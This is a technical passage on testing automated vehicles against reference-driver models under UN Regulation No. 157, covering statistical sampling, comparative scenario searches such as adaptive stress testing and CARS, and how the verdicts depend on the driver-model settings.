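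The saving comes from the 60 scenarios in which both drivers collide, because these cancel out in a paired comparison. If the drivers had never collided in the same scenario, pairing would have saved nothing.

The sample gives strong evidence that the vehicle does better than the reference driver on average over these scenarios. The violation rate is less certain, because five violations in 10,000 scenarios are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1.6 to 11.7 in 10,000.

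### Statistical model checking

*Statistical model checking* generalizes this kind of sampling to formulas that involve probabilities. Wang and colleagues extended it to hyperproperties. To test whether the violation rate is below a limit, their procedure would draw pairs of runs in batches and check each for a violation. After each batch, it compares the observed rate with the limit to get a provisional answer, then calculates the risk that this answer is wrong. It stops when the risk falls below a chosen level, such as 5%. With N pairs and no violations, the calculated risk for a limit v is (1 − v)ᴺ, the same expression as before.

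Wang and colleagues state that the procedure eventually stops and that its answer is correct with at least the chosen probability. They assume the true rate doesn't exactly equal the limit, because if it did, no amount of sampling could favour one side. Many earlier methods required the user to specify a minimum distance between the true rate and the limit.

The procedure can exceed its guaranteed error limit because it checks the data repeatedly and stops at the first convincing result, while the error calculation is valid for a sample size fixed in advance. Suppose a condition holds in just under half of all pairs, and the procedure tests whether it holds in more than half, with a 5% error limit and a check after every pair. If the first five pairs all satisfy the condition, the calculated risk is 1/32, or 3.1%, so the procedure stops with the wrong answer. It also stops wrongly if seven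 of the first eight satisfy it, because the calculated risk is then 3.5%. The probability that one of these happens is about 13/256, or 5.1%, which is already over the limit after eight pairs, and later checks add to the error.

An engineer can avoid this by fixing the sample size beforehand, or by allowing a 2.5% risk at the first check, 1.25% at the second, and so on. The flaw matters most when the true value is close to the limit. In Wang and colleagues' tests on a simulated thermostat, the procedure was right in at least 99 of 100 repetitions for every setting. De Gelder and Op den Camp's rule for repeating a scenario has the same flaw, which may slightly blur their boundary between preventable and unpreventable scenarios.

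The procedure can also compare two probabilities, as dominance in collision probability requires. It estimates the vehicle's and the reference driver's collision probabilities in one scenario and stops when the estimates are precise enough to tell which is larger. If the automated vehicle drove exactly like the reference driver, the two probabilities would be equal, and the procedure couldn't reliably confirm that the vehicle is "at least as safe". A regulator could solve this by allowing a small margin, for example one extra collision per 1,000 runs.

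Comparing the vehicle with the reference driver in every scenario is impossible when there are infinitely many. Wang and colleagues' logic allows one probability statement to contain another, so a regulator could require that in at least 99.9% of scenarios, weighted by frequency, the vehicle is no more likely to collide than the reference driver. By the 3/n rule, about 3,000 randomly drawn scenarios would all have to pass. But whether the vehicle passes a scenario is itself estimated from repeated runs. If 1% of these verdicts were wrong, that would be 30 of the 3,000, and the error rate would be ten times the 0.1% of scenarios that the requirement allows the vehicle to fail. Each verdict therefore has to be far more than 99% reliable, which takes many more runs.

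### Errors that more runs do not reduce

These error limits apply only to the distribution the engineer samples from. De Gelder and Op den Camp's data came from one route, in daylight and good weather. Suppose a vehicle commits no violations in dry conditions but one in every 100 cut-ins in the rain, and a tenth of cut-ins happen in the rain. Its overall violation rate is 10 in 10,000. A sample based on dry-weather data would contain no violations, however large it was, and 10,000 runs would appear to show a rate of at most 3 in 10,000.

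Errors in the simulator don't average out either, however many scenarios are sampled. Suppose the simulated radar detects a cut-in 0.2 seconds earlier than the real one does. In the standard cut-in, the gap shrinks by 1.1 metres in that time, so if the simulated vehicle needs an initial gap of 11.5 metres, the real one needs 12.6. The reference driver from performance model 1 needs 12.1 metres. The simulation therefore shows no violation at any gap, but the real vehicle violates the requirement at every gap between 12.1 and 12.6 metres.

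## How does one search for scenarios where only the reference driver avoids the collision?

With random sampling, most runs test scenarios that both drivers handle easily. A search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next scenario, so it can find a rare failure much sooner. But engineers usually set up such searches to find collisions of any kind, which can lead the search away from scenarios where only the reference driver avoids the collision.

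In the standard cut-in, the automated vehicle from the previous section needs an initial gap of 12.4 metres to avoid a collision, while the driver from performance model 1 needs 12.1. All the violations therefore lie between those two gaps. A search that minimises the vehicle's safety margin keeps shortening the gap until it is only a metre or two, where no driver could avoid the collision.

*Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Calò, Arcaini and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of searching for avoidable collisions, meaning those the same vehicle would have avoided with different settings in its path planner. The first method searches for a collision and then for settings that avoid it, while the second searches for both at once. The second found more avoidable collisions, including in cases where the first found none. The first sometimes settled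 on collisions so severe that no settings could avoid them.

### A score for the comparison

A comparative search needs a number that falls as a scenario gets closer to being a violation. Give each run a safety score that is positive if the driver avoids the collision and negative if not. In the standard cut-in, the score can be the smallest gap in metres during the run. If the cars collide, the simulator lets them pass through each other and records the overlap as a negative gap. Let mₐ(s) be the automated vehicle's score in scenario s and mᵣ(s) the reference driver's. The search then minimises

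J(s) = max(mₐ(s), −mᵣ(s))

The larger of two numbers is below zero only if both are. J(s) is therefore negative only if the vehicle collides and the reference driver doesn't, which is a violation. Three initial gaps give these scores:

| Initial gap | Vehicle's score | Reference driver's score | J | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | −2.4 | −2.1 | 2.1 | Both collide |
| 12.3 m | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Violation |
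| 15 m | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.6 | Both avoid the collision |

J falls steadily from either side to its minimum at a gap of 12.25 metres, in the middle of the range where violations occur. At 10 metres J is high because the reference driver also collides, so the search moves to larger gaps, whereas a search for collisions would move to smaller ones.

Both scores should use the same unit. If one were in metres and the other in km/h, the sign of J would still be right, but the search might mainly optimise whichever score had the larger numbers. For random drivers, the search can minimise the reference driver's collision probability minus the vehicle's, but must then repeat every scenario many times.

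### Filtering collisions after the search

The simplest method keeps the ordinary search and adds a filter:

1. search for scenarios in which the automated vehicle collides;
2. run the reference driver through each of them;
3. keep those in which the reference driver avoids the collision.

Engineers can apply this filter to any existing search tool or collection of simulated crashes. But *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) points out that the search takes no account of the second system. If every collision it finds has an initial gap below 5 metres, the filter removes them all.

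Some filters don't use a reference driver. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, assigns fault by rules. A vehicle is not at fault if it is standing still, or if it is keeping to its lane and another car hits it from behind. It is at fault if it drives into something ahead or touches a pedestrian or cyclist. These rules are quick to apply, but they don't determine whether a collision was preventable. If a slower car cuts in 2 metres ahead and the vehicle hits it from behind, the vehicle is at fault even though no driver could have avoided the collision.

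*Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) searches for safe paths the vehicle could have taken instead. Its results suggest that an ideal system could have avoided more than 90% of the generated accidents by acting about 2 seconds before impact. An ideal system is a much higher standard than a careful driver, who may have no reason to act that early.

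*Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses a simpler check. A collision counts as avoidable if, at any moment in the last 2 seconds, the vehicle had at least 5 metres of space to one side or enough clear road ahead to stop. The stopping distance assumes braking at 6.5 m/s² and adds 1.5 metres, which makes 22.9 metres at 60 km/h. It includes no reaction time, and allowing 0.75 seconds would add 12.5 metres. Read literally, the check also counts a collision as avoidable when another car swerved in half a second before impact, because the road was clear a moment earlier. Ghazal and colleagues call the result weak evidence of a correctable fault.

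By this check, 39.8% of the collisions were avoidable in one test set-up and 80.3% in the other. The set-ups differed in how the tested vehicle chose its speed, so the share of avoidable collisions depends on the test set-up as much as on the search method.

### The Fuzzy Safety Model as a filter

Xiao and colleagues use performance model 2, the Fuzzy Safety Model, as the filter. Their method, CARS, makes another car in simulated traffic behave dangerously:

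1. At each step, a classifier estimates which surrounding car is most likely to create a conflict. CARS switches to a new car only after it has ranked first for five steps in a row.
2. A generative model, trained on recorded traffic, produces that car's movements.
3. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, trains the model to approach the automated vehicle and collide with it.
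4. After a collision, CARS keeps the other car's path and replaces the automated vehicle's response with the Fuzzy Safety Model's braking.

The published reward for CARS does not include a reference driver, although Xiao and colleagues describe the method as optimising for collisions that a careful driver would avoid. The reward favours getting closer to the vehicle, moving sideways towards it and hitting it, and penalises taking too long. The Fuzzy Safety Model is used only to judge collisions after they have been generated. CARS may find so many preventable collisions because its reward favours a sustained approach over a sudden swerve, which gives the reference driver time to brake.

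The main test used nuScenes, a set of recordings of city traffic in Boston and Singapore. CARS produced 408 collisions, of which the Fuzzy Safety Model avoided 362. Xiao and colleagues applied the same filter to three other generators:

| Generator | Preventable collisions | Share of its collisions | Time steps with infeasible movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 30 | 7.3% | 36.39% |
| SafeSim | 13 | 44.8% | 12.94% |
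| Bezier-CAT | 121 | 21.1% | 73.08% |
| CARS | 362 | 88.7% | 0.04% |

The attacking car's movement counts as infeasible if it exceeds a limit on acceleration, jerk or sideways acceleration. The share of SafeSim's collisions that were preventable, 44.8%, is uncertain because it is based on only about 29 collisions (13 preventable collisions divided by 0.448).

In these runs, a research planner of the same general type as the attacking car's model drove the vehicle under test. CARS had trained against this planner, but the results barely changed with two others. The Fuzzy Safety Model avoided 87.8% of the collisions that a simpler version of the planner had, and 86.0% of those that CTG, a planner of a different design, had. In Chinese motorway traffic, the share was 76.4%. None of the three planners is a complete driving system of the kind an authority would approve.

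Xiao and colleagues also checked the 408 collisions against a Japanese careful-driver model, which avoided 79.7% of them, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which avoided 97.1%. All three reference drivers avoided the collision in 73.8% of cases, and none did in 2.2%. The clearest failures are the 129 collisions that the Fuzzy Safety Model avoided with no more than comfortable braking.

The replay may make some collisions look more preventable than they were. According to the published formulas, it subtracts the reference driver's braking from the car's recorded speed, so any braking by the planner remains in the replay. If the planner was already slowing at 3 m/s² and the reference driver brakes at 6 m/s², the replayed car slows at 9 m/s², which is 1.5 times what the Fuzzy Safety Model allows. Some of the 362 collisions might therefore be preventable only with both drivers' braking combined,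 in which case the 88.7% would not be a guaranteed lower bound.

### Starting from the reference driver's limit

Filtering can also start with the reference driver. In *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026) calculated when a careful driver would avoid an oncoming car that makes a U-turn or swerves around an obstacle. Their driver model comes from the Japanese car makers' association and has the same reaction values as performance model 1. They then tested automated vehicles in scenarios close to the boundary between avoidable and unavoidable collisions.

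Autoware, an open-source driving system that some commercial taxis and buses use, collided in some of the avoidable scenarios. Six systems that had learned to drive from examples also did. Adding a safety shield, which checks Autoware's control commands while it drives, substantially improved its results.

In the standard cut-in, this method would search gaps just above 12.1 metres first and find the violations there. But it can miss a failure in an easy cut-in by a vehicle that reacts quickly in close ones, for example because its camera doesn't recognise a white lorry 40 metres ahead.

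### Evolutionary and Bayesian optimisation

Optimisation methods use J itself to choose the next scenarios. An evolutionary search works in rounds:

1. draw a group of scenarios at random;
2. run both drivers through each scenario and calculate J;
3. keep the scenarios with the lowest values;
4. combine the parameters of the survivors and change some of them slightly;
5. return to step 2 with the new scenarios.

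Averaging the initial gaps of 10 and 15 metres gives 12.5 metres, where J is 0.1. A small random change to 12.3 metres lowers J to −0.1, which is a violation. *PAFOT* (2024) describes an ordinary evolutionary search, in which other cars move among nine positions around the automated vehicle until one of them causes a collision. Replacing its objective with J would make the search comparative, but each scenario would need a second run.

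Bayesian optimisation needs fewer runs, which matters when each one takes minutes. It fits a statistical model to the results so far to predict the score of every untested scenario and the uncertainty of each prediction. The next run tests a scenario whose score could plausibly be very low, and the result updates the model.

It helps to model each driver's score separately. Runs at 10 and 15 metres give J values of 2.1 and 2.6, from which one wouldn't predict a violation in between. But the vehicle's scores are −2.4 and 2.6, and the reference driver's are −2.1 and 2.9. Straight lines through these scores cross zero at 12.4 metres for the vehicle and 12.1 metres for the reference driver, so two pairs of runs are enough to predict violations between those distances. With realistic software the scores don't lie on straight lines, and the search needs more runs.

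### Differential adaptive stress testing

The methods so far search over a few numbers that describe a whole scenario. *Adaptive stress testing* instead varies what happens at each moment, such as whether another car turns or brakes, and uses reinforcement learning to find sequences of events that lead to a failure. Lee and colleagues extended it to *differential adaptive stress testing*, which searches for sequences in which one system fails and a second does not.

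Lee and colleagues developed this search method for aircraft. ACAS X, a new system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, was due to replace an older one called TCAS. The researchers wanted to find encounters in which only the new system allowed a near mid-air collision, meaning that two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

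Two simulators ran side by side, identical except for the collision avoidance system. At every step, the search gave both simulators the same new seed, a number that determines their random draws. The pilots therefore flew identically until the systems gave different advice. Because each step had a new seed, an extra draw in one simulator could not shift the draws in later steps.

At the end of a run, the search received a reward with two parts:

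- for ACAS X, a bonus R for a near collision, or minus the miss distance if there was none;
- for TCAS, a penalty of R for a near collision, or plus the miss distance if there was none.

The search also received the natural logarithm of the probability of each random event along the way. An event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 subtracts 6.9 points and one with a probability of 1 in 10 subtracts 2.3, so the search favours the more likely failures among those it finds.

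This reward works only if R is large enough. Suppose R is 40, distances are in metres, and we leave out the probabilities. A run in which the new system fails and the old one avoids a collision by 0.5 metres scores 40.5. A run in which the new system avoids a collision by 1 metre and the old one by 50 scores 49, although neither fails. J doesn't have this problem, because a wide miss by the reference driver can't make up for the vehicle avoiding the collision.

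The search stores the seeds it has tried in a tree, in which each branch is a sequence of seeds. At each fork it either tries a new seed or follows the existing one with the highest value of

average reward + c × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to the fork, n is the number of times the search has tried that seed there, and c determines how much it explores. Suppose N is 100 and c is 10. A seed with 80 tries and an average reward of 5 scores 7.4, and one with 20 tries and an average of 4 scores 8.8, so the search tries the second one next. Beyond the end of the tree it picks seeds at random until the run is over, then updates the averages. It needs no access to the inner workings of either system, which suited Lee and colleagues because they had only the compiled programs.

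They searched 2,700 starting situations, with 3,000 pairs of runs for each, and kept the ten highest-scoring encounters from each search. Of these 27,000 encounters, 28 contained a near mid-air collision. On large sets of simulated encounters, ACAS X had reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54% compared with the older TCAS, so it was clearly better on average but did worse in some encounters.

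ACAS X gives its warnings later to avoid unnecessary ones, and the failures also showed the drawback of this: when an aircraft was climbing or descending fast, the pilots sometimes had too little time to respond. In several of these encounters, TCAS had warned them earlier. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two systems' roles in the search, they found 39 near collisions. This is consistent with ACAS X being safer, but the two counts aren't failure rates, because the search selected the encounters.

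To apply the method to cars, an engineer would replace ACAS X with the automated vehicle and TCAS with the reference driver. The random draws would then control the surrounding traffic.

### Scores that give no direction

A search needs scores that change gradually. If every run scored 1 for avoiding the collision and −1 for colliding, J would be 1 at every gap outside the 0.3-metre range that contains the violations, and the search would be no better than guessing. Scores in metres can also stay constant. In the standard cut-in, for example, the driver from performance model 1 ends with 7.5 metres to spare at every initial gap above 19.6 metres.

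Reactive traffic can make the score change abruptly between nearly identical scenarios. If another driver cuts in only when the gap is at least 8 metres, a scenario with a gap of 7.9 metres has no cut-in, so its score does not indicate that a gap of 8 metres would lead to a collision. Restarting the search from many scenarios helps but takes more runs.

### Implausible traffic

The comparative target excludes situations where even the reference driver would crash, but it still allows unrealistic ones. If another car weaves in and out of the lane five times, for example, an automated vehicle may fail to avoid a collision that the reference driver avoids by braking. This is a violation in the model, even though hardly anyone drives like that.

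Physical limits remove some of these cases. When Xiao and colleagues kept only preventable collisions in which the attacking car never exceeded a limit, 352 of CARS's 362 remained, compared with 3 of STRIVE's 30 and none of SafeSim's or Bezier-CAT's. But a car can weave without exceeding any physical limit, so discouraging weaving requires a probability term like the one in Lee and colleagues' reward. Even with that term, all the failures Lee and colleagues found in ACAS X were rare in practice.

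### Many copies of one failure

Once a search has found a violation, small changes to the scenario usually produce more. The 28 near collisions of ACAS X came from only 10 starting situations. A manufacturer that reports 500 violations may have found the same fault 500 times, so it should group violations by cause before counting them.

In *From Conflicts to Collisions*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) broadened the search by first looking for many kinds of conflict between road users and then altering each one until it led to a collision. On Apollo, Baidu's driving software, a single search found up to 12 distinct types of collision, twice as many as earlier methods. Ghazal and colleagues use one language model to write scenarios and a more capable one to revise the first model's instructions when the collision rate and the time to collision stop improving.

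### Errors in the reference run

A search for violations also finds scenarios in which the reference driver does well for the wrong reason. If the reference driver can see through parked vans, for example, the search will return many scenarios with a pedestrian hidden behind one. Such errors will be more common in the search results than in a random sample.

The simulator can cause the same problem. *ICSFuzz* (2024) reports that the collision detectors in driving simulators sometimes miss collisions. If the detector misses the reference driver's collision, a scenario in which both drivers crash looks like a violation.

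Engineers should therefore confirm each violation before relying on it. They can replay both runs, check the distances without using the detector, and check that the reference driver responded only to what a person could have seen. Changing the scenario slightly shows whether the result depends on a few centimetres. Repeating the test with a second reference driver is also useful. De Gelder and Op den Camp warn that whether a collision is preventable depends strongly on the driver model.

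### When a search finds nothing

One confirmed violation disproves scenario-wise dominance, however the engineers found it, but finding none is much weaker evidence that dominance holds. Lee and colleagues also searched 100 encounters for near collisions with ACAS X in use and found them in 18. For the other 82, they couldn't tell whether no near collision was possible or the search had missed one. The 3/n rule for random samples doesn't apply here, because a search doesn't draw its scenarios independently from traffic.

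An unsuccessful search can rule out violations in part of the parameter space if engineers know a limit on how fast J can change. In the standard cut-in, J changes by at most 1 metre for each metre of initial gap. At a gap of 15 metres, J is 2.6 metres, so it can't fall below zero between 12.4 and 17.6 metres. At 10 metres, J is 2.1 metres, which rules out violations between 7.9 and 12.1 metres. Two pairs of runs therefore rule out violations at every gap from 7.9 to 17.6 metres except between 12.1 and 12.4, where the violations are. Such a limit is hard to establish for real driving software, because a tiny change in the scenario can switch the vehicle from braking to not braking.

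## How far does the verdict depend on the reference driver's settings?

A violation found by a search can disappear if the reference driver responds slightly later. The automated vehicle in the last two sections needs an initial gap of 12.4 metres in the standard cut-in, and the driver from performance model 1 needs 12.1. If that driver responded 0.1 seconds later, it would need 12.6 metres, and the automated vehicle would have no violations in this cut-in.

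### Changing one setting at a time

The gap that model 1's driver needs has two parts:

gap needed = V × (0.375 m ÷ sideways speed + 1.15 s) + braking distance

braking distance = V²/(2b) + Vb/(2J) − b³/(24J²)

V is the closing speed, b the maximum deceleration and J the jerk. The first term of the braking distance is what the driver would need if full braking came at once, the second is the extra distance while the brakes build up, and the third is a small correction. (The equation assumes that the brakes reach their maximum before the speeds match, which is true in every case below.)

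The table shows how the boundary moves when only one setting changes. The second column covers the standard cut-in. In the third, the car behind is travelling at 130 km/h and the other car at 58 km/h, so the gap closes at 20 m/s.

| Change to model 1 | Closing speed 5.6 m/s | Closing speed 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| None (gap needed) | 12.1 m | 62.7 m |
| Delay 0.1 s longer | +0.56 m | +2.0 m |
| Wandering zone 0.1 m wider | +0.56 m | +2.0 m |
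| Maximum braking 6 instead of 7.6 m/s² | +0.25 m | +5.8 m |
| Jerk halved | +1.3 m | +5.7 m |
| Time-to-collision limit 1.5 s instead of 2 s | No change | Collision at any gap |

The driver keeps approaching at the full closing speed, V, during the delay, so each extra 0.1 seconds of delay shortens the remaining gap by 0.1 × V. Widening the wandering zone by 10 centimetres has the same effect, because a car moving sideways at 1 m/s takes 0.1 seconds to cross the extra width.

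Weaker brakes make little difference in the standard cut-in. Lowering the maximum deceleration to 6 m/s² adds 0.54 metres to the first term of the braking distance. But at the same jerk the brakes reach the lower maximum sooner, which takes 0.35 metres off the second term. The correction adds 0.06 metres, so the boundary shifts by 0.25 metres in total. If the build-up time were held at 0.6 seconds instead of the jerk being held fixed, the shift would be 0.56 metres, so anyone who reports such a result should state what they held fixed.

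At 20 m/s the closing speed is 3.6 times that in the standard cut-in. The distance added by a longer delay also rises by a factor of 3.6, but the braking distance V²/(2b) grows with the square of the speed, so the extra 0.54 metres from weaker brakes becomes 7.0 metres. The quicker build-up of braking saves only 1.3 metres of that. After that saving, the weaker brakes have the same effect as 0.29 seconds of extra delay, compared with 0.04 seconds in the standard cut-in.

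The last row shows that a setting can have no effect in one scenario and decide the verdict in another. Model 1's driver doesn't brake until the time to collision falls below 2 seconds. At 20 m/s the driver needs 32.2 metres to brake. Lowering the limit to 1.5 seconds would delay braking until 30 metres are left, so the driver would hit the other car at about 21 km/h, no matter how far ahead it changed lanes.

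Kristiansson (2022) simulated model 1 in a grid of cut-ins at 60 km/h for a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, *Method development for evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*. The simulations used a delay of 0.75, 1.15 or 1.55 seconds and, separately, a wandering zone of 0.2, 0.375 or 0.55 metres. Changing the delay generally made more difference. The equation gives the same result for the standard cut-in, where 0.4 seconds of delay makes a difference of 2.2 metres and 0.175 metres of wandering zone makes a difference of only 1.0 metre.

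None of these settings made model 1 as good as model 2 overall, not even giving it model 2's reaction time of 0.75 seconds. With that reaction time, model 1 still has to wait for the other car to leave the wandering zone, and it loses 2.1 metres by waiting in the standard cut-in.

### Thirty-eight near-crashes

If small changes in delay matter this much, the values in United Nations Regulation No. 157 need good evidence behind them. Another Chalmers thesis, *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (Olleja, 2026), finds little such evidence. Model 1's values appear to come from a small sample of people in a Japanese driving simulator, with no direct link to how competent or careful those people were.

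Olleja and colleagues compared both models with what people did in real near-crashes. The recordings came from SHRP2, an American project that fitted cameras and radar to the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers. The researchers started with 685 conflicts caused by another car changing lanes or merging, three of which ended in a crash. An earlier project had reviewed 209 of the near-crashes and kept 51. It left out slow traffic, harmless cut-ins, curved roads, distracted drivers and drivers who steered out of danger, since neither model can steer. Another 13 were dropped because of poor video or unclear braking, which left 38.

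The researchers recovered the other car's path by drawing boxes around it in the video, and corrected the distances with radar where they could. They assumed the human driver's evasive action began when the driver's car first slowed at 0.2 m/s², and replaced its recorded motion after that with a constant speed. Each model then took over at the point where it would start braking. The other car kept to its recorded path.

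| | Human drivers | Performance model 1 | Performance model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in which the driver braked | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Timing compared with the human | – | Later in 27 of 34 (79%) | Earlier in 28 of 38 (74%) |
| Median difference | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked while the other car was still fully in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Collisions | 0 | 3 | 0 |

In three of the four events where model 1 never braked, the time to collision was above 2 seconds at the end of the reaction time and then rose, because the other car was accelerating. In the fourth, the driver's car had already begun to pass. None of the four ended in a collision.

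Model 1 collided in 3 of the 38 near-crashes, but many of the 38 needed no response. When the researchers simulated a driver who never braked, only 24 ended in a collision. Model 1 therefore failed in 3 of the 24 events that needed a response, or 13%. With so few events, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%, even if we treat them as a random sample.

The threshold of 0.2 m/s² makes the human drivers look quick to brake, because lifting off the accelerator can slow a car by more than that. Some of them may not have been braking yet. This could explain part of model 1's half-second lag, and it would make model 2's lead more striking. It can't explain the three collisions, which the drivers in the recordings avoided.

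### Why the models differ from people

All three collisions happened when the other car moved sideways relatively fast. Olleja and colleagues attribute the collisions to two features of model 1. Its driver notices only the other car's position, not its sideways speed, and takes the same time to respond however urgent the situation is.

In the standard cut-in, model 1's driver brakes just before the other car reaches the driver's path. If the other car moves sideways at 2 m/s, it arrives after 0.8 seconds, but the driver still brakes only after 1.34 seconds. The faster swerve reduces the gap this driver needs by about a metre, but it would reduce the gap much more for a person who reacted to the swerve itself.

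Model 2 has almost the opposite problem. Its driver extends both cars' paths into the future and looks for a risk of collision, however distant. In five events this driver braked more than 2 seconds before the human. In one, it braked for a car still two lanes away.

This is because the Regulation's lateral check compares the time the other car needs to cross over with the time the driver needs to pass it, which grows with the gap. At the speeds of the standard cut-in, a car 10 metres ahead has to move sideways at about 0.46 m/s before the check identifies a risk. For a car 40 metres ahead, about 0.18 m/s is enough, so the driver reacts to slower drift when the other car is farther away, even though there is more time to wait. The braking at 40 metres is at least gentle, starting from a demand of 0.7 m/s².

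### Were these drivers competent and careful?

The comparison means little without knowing how good the human drivers were. Olleja and colleagues discuss several ways in which the selection could have tilted the sample:

- 66% of the drivers were under 35, compared with 32% of American licence holders, and young drivers tend to detect hazards less quickly;
- SHRP2 found most events by looking for harsh braking or swerving, so it missed drivers who slowed down early and never had an emergency;
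- it also missed drivers who overlooked the danger and were lucky, which makes the sample look safer;
- leaving out distracted drivers also makes it look safer, though distraction contributed to only 6.3% of the 685 events;
- leaving out the mildest conflicts probably makes it look riskier.

They can't determine the overall effect, but they think the drivers were more like average or somewhat less safe than average drivers than like competent and careful ones. If so, a model of a careful driver should brake earlier than these drivers did. Model 1 then brakes too late by more than the median suggests, and model 2 may be partly justified in braking early.

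The model was tested only on conflicts in which people had avoided a collision, which favours the people in the comparison. Leaving out the crashes can't have improved their record by much, though, because crashes made up less than 0.5% of the original conflicts. If the researchers had picked only the successes from a large number of failures, any model would have crashed in some of the selected events.

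At the closing speed of the standard cut-in, the gap shrinks by 2.8 metres in half a second. A driver who braked that much sooner than model 1 would need an initial gap of about 9.3 metres, which is closer to model 2's 8.0 than to model 1's 12.1. This estimate is rough, because the median comes from cut-ins at many speeds and an individual lead could be much longer or shorter.

### The comparison on motorway data

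The earlier evidence favoured model 2. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, the 2022 paper by the model's designers, found that it classified real traffic better than the Regulation's two original models and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety did. Olleja and colleagues point out that the data were everyday driving from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways.

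HighD covers 110,000 vehicles, but very few of them braked hard. In the first study of his thesis, Olleja turned highD recordings into rear-end crashes by simulating a following driver who never responded. The simulated crashes were less severe than real crashes from a German accident database and left more time to react. Everyday motorway data can show how a reference driver behaves when little is happening, but the Regulation uses the reference driver to judge emergencies.

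Both comparisons found that model 2 is sensitive and rarely has a collision where people avoid one. On highD, its driver often reacted to cars that moved sideways without ever crossing the lane line. Neither data set can show whether the model avoids collisions that careful people would not, because people avoided a collision in all 38 near-crashes and collisions are almost absent from ordinary traffic. Testing this requires crashes in which an attentive driver did everything reasonable and still hit the other car, which is why Olleja and colleagues recommend including crashes in future validation.

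### Noticing a lane change

Much of the disagreement between the two models concerns when a lane change begins. A study in Olleja's thesis defines the start as the moment when the car reaches a sideways speed of 0.15 m/s or, failing that, when it is moving towards the new lane and is within 5 centimetres of the line. This definition is stricter than model 2's but, unlike model 1's, doesn't rely on position alone.

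The researchers tried thresholds from 0.10 to 0.30 m/s on real lane changes around Gothenburg. At 0.20 m/s and above, the distance to the line decided every case. They found 0.15 m/s the most accurate, although it produced some false alarms.

Using this definition in model 1 would remove the 0.375 seconds of waiting in the standard cut-in and move the boundary from 12.1 to 10.0 metres. But it would also make the driver react often to cars that were only drifting within their lane. The sideways speed of cars keeping to their lane stayed below 0.17 m/s 90% of the time, so it exceeded 0.15 m/s more than a tenth of the time. The researchers were marking lane changes they knew had happened, whereas a driver has to decide whether to react before knowing if a lane change will follow.

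Olleja therefore argues that a reference driver also needs a measure of urgency, such as how soon the other car will enter the lane at its current sideways speed. One option is a model in which the driver responds once enough evidence has accumulated. In the published version of the near-crash study, Olleja and colleagues write that both UN models lack a measure of urgency.

### What a wrong reference driver does to approval

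If the reference driver's settings are too lenient, some collisions that a careful person would have avoided count as unpreventable, and an authority can approve a vehicle that has them. In the standard cut-in, a vehicle that needs 12 metres passes under model 1, although a person who braked half a second sooner would need only about 9.3. The Regulation separately requires the vehicle to avoid any collision it safely can. That requirement might still rule out such a vehicle, but the Regulation provides no model for checking it.

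An overcautious reference driver causes the opposite error. Suppose a car drifts slightly within its lane and two seconds later swerves across the line. Model 2's driver may slow down during the drift and so avoid a collision. A careful person would rightly have ignored the drift and might have been unable to avoid the swerve. The scenario still counts as preventable, so the authority may reject a vehicle that drives as well as any careful person. If that vehicle is safer than ordinary traffic, delaying its approval also leads to deaths, though nobody can identify the people it would have saved.

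Olleja and colleagues also worry that manufacturers will copy the reference driver. A vehicle that brakes whenever model 2 would brake could annoy its passengers and surprise the drivers behind it. The Regulation doesn't require such copying, since it compares collisions, not braking times. A vehicle with brakes as strong as model 1's can match model 2 in the standard cut-in by starting to brake within 0.8 seconds of the first sideways movement, and it can ignore slow drifts. The incentive to copy is strongest in scenarios like the drift and swerve, where only early braking helps.

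The word "guidance" in the Regulation adds to the problem. Olleja fears that manufacturers will treat the models as the target and consider any system that beats them good enough.

### Testing the reference driver first

The most direct response is to validate the reference driver before judging vehicles by it. Olleja and colleagues want tests on everyday driving, near-crashes and crashes, for every type of scenario the model is meant to cover. They also want to compare the timing of braking, because a model can avoid a collision for the wrong reason. Model 2 had no collisions in the near-crashes, which would have looked like a complete success if they had counted only collisions.

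Validation requires deciding which people to imitate. Olleja discusses asking participants to drive carefully, or having driving instructors demonstrate how they teach a manoeuvre. One could also record ordinary drivers and set the standard for safe behaviour at a percentile, such as the 80th. That standard becomes too strict when drivers must meet it on several traits at once. If reaction time, following distance and braking were unrelated, only one driver in 125 would be in the safest fifth on all three.

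### Reporting a range of verdicts

Better data will reduce the uncertainty about the settings but not remove it. An authority can deal with the remaining uncertainty by repeating the comparison over a range of plausible settings.

In the standard cut-in with the Regulation's brakes, a delay between 0.75 and 1.55 seconds and a wandering zone between 0.2 and 0.55 metres, the most alert driver needs an initial gap of 8.9 metres to avoid a collision and the least alert needs 15.3. An automated vehicle that collides from a gap above 15.3 metres therefore commits a violation under every setting, while one that collides only below 8.9 metres commits none under any setting. For collisions from gaps between these two values, the verdict depends on the settings, and the authority should say so.

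It helps to report the delay at which the verdict changes. For the vehicle that needs 12.4 metres, the violations disappear if the reference driver's delay is longer than 1.21 seconds, barely more than the Regulation's 1.15. For a vehicle that needed 16 metres, the delay would have to exceed 1.86 seconds. The result for the first vehicle is therefore inconclusive, while the result for the second would hold under any reasonable view of a careful driver.

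The full range is wider than it needs to be, because few drivers combine the longest delay with the widest wandering zone. If researchers know how the traits vary together, they can sample drivers from that joint distribution and report the share who would have avoided the collision. Judging by the earlier table, the delay is the most important trait to measure for cut-ins at a low closing speed, but at 20 m/s an authority also needs good measurements of the brakes.

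This kind of range covers only the driver's settings, and every driver in it still ignores sideways speed. The choice of scenario parameters is a separate source of error that varying the driver can't reveal.

### Asking several models

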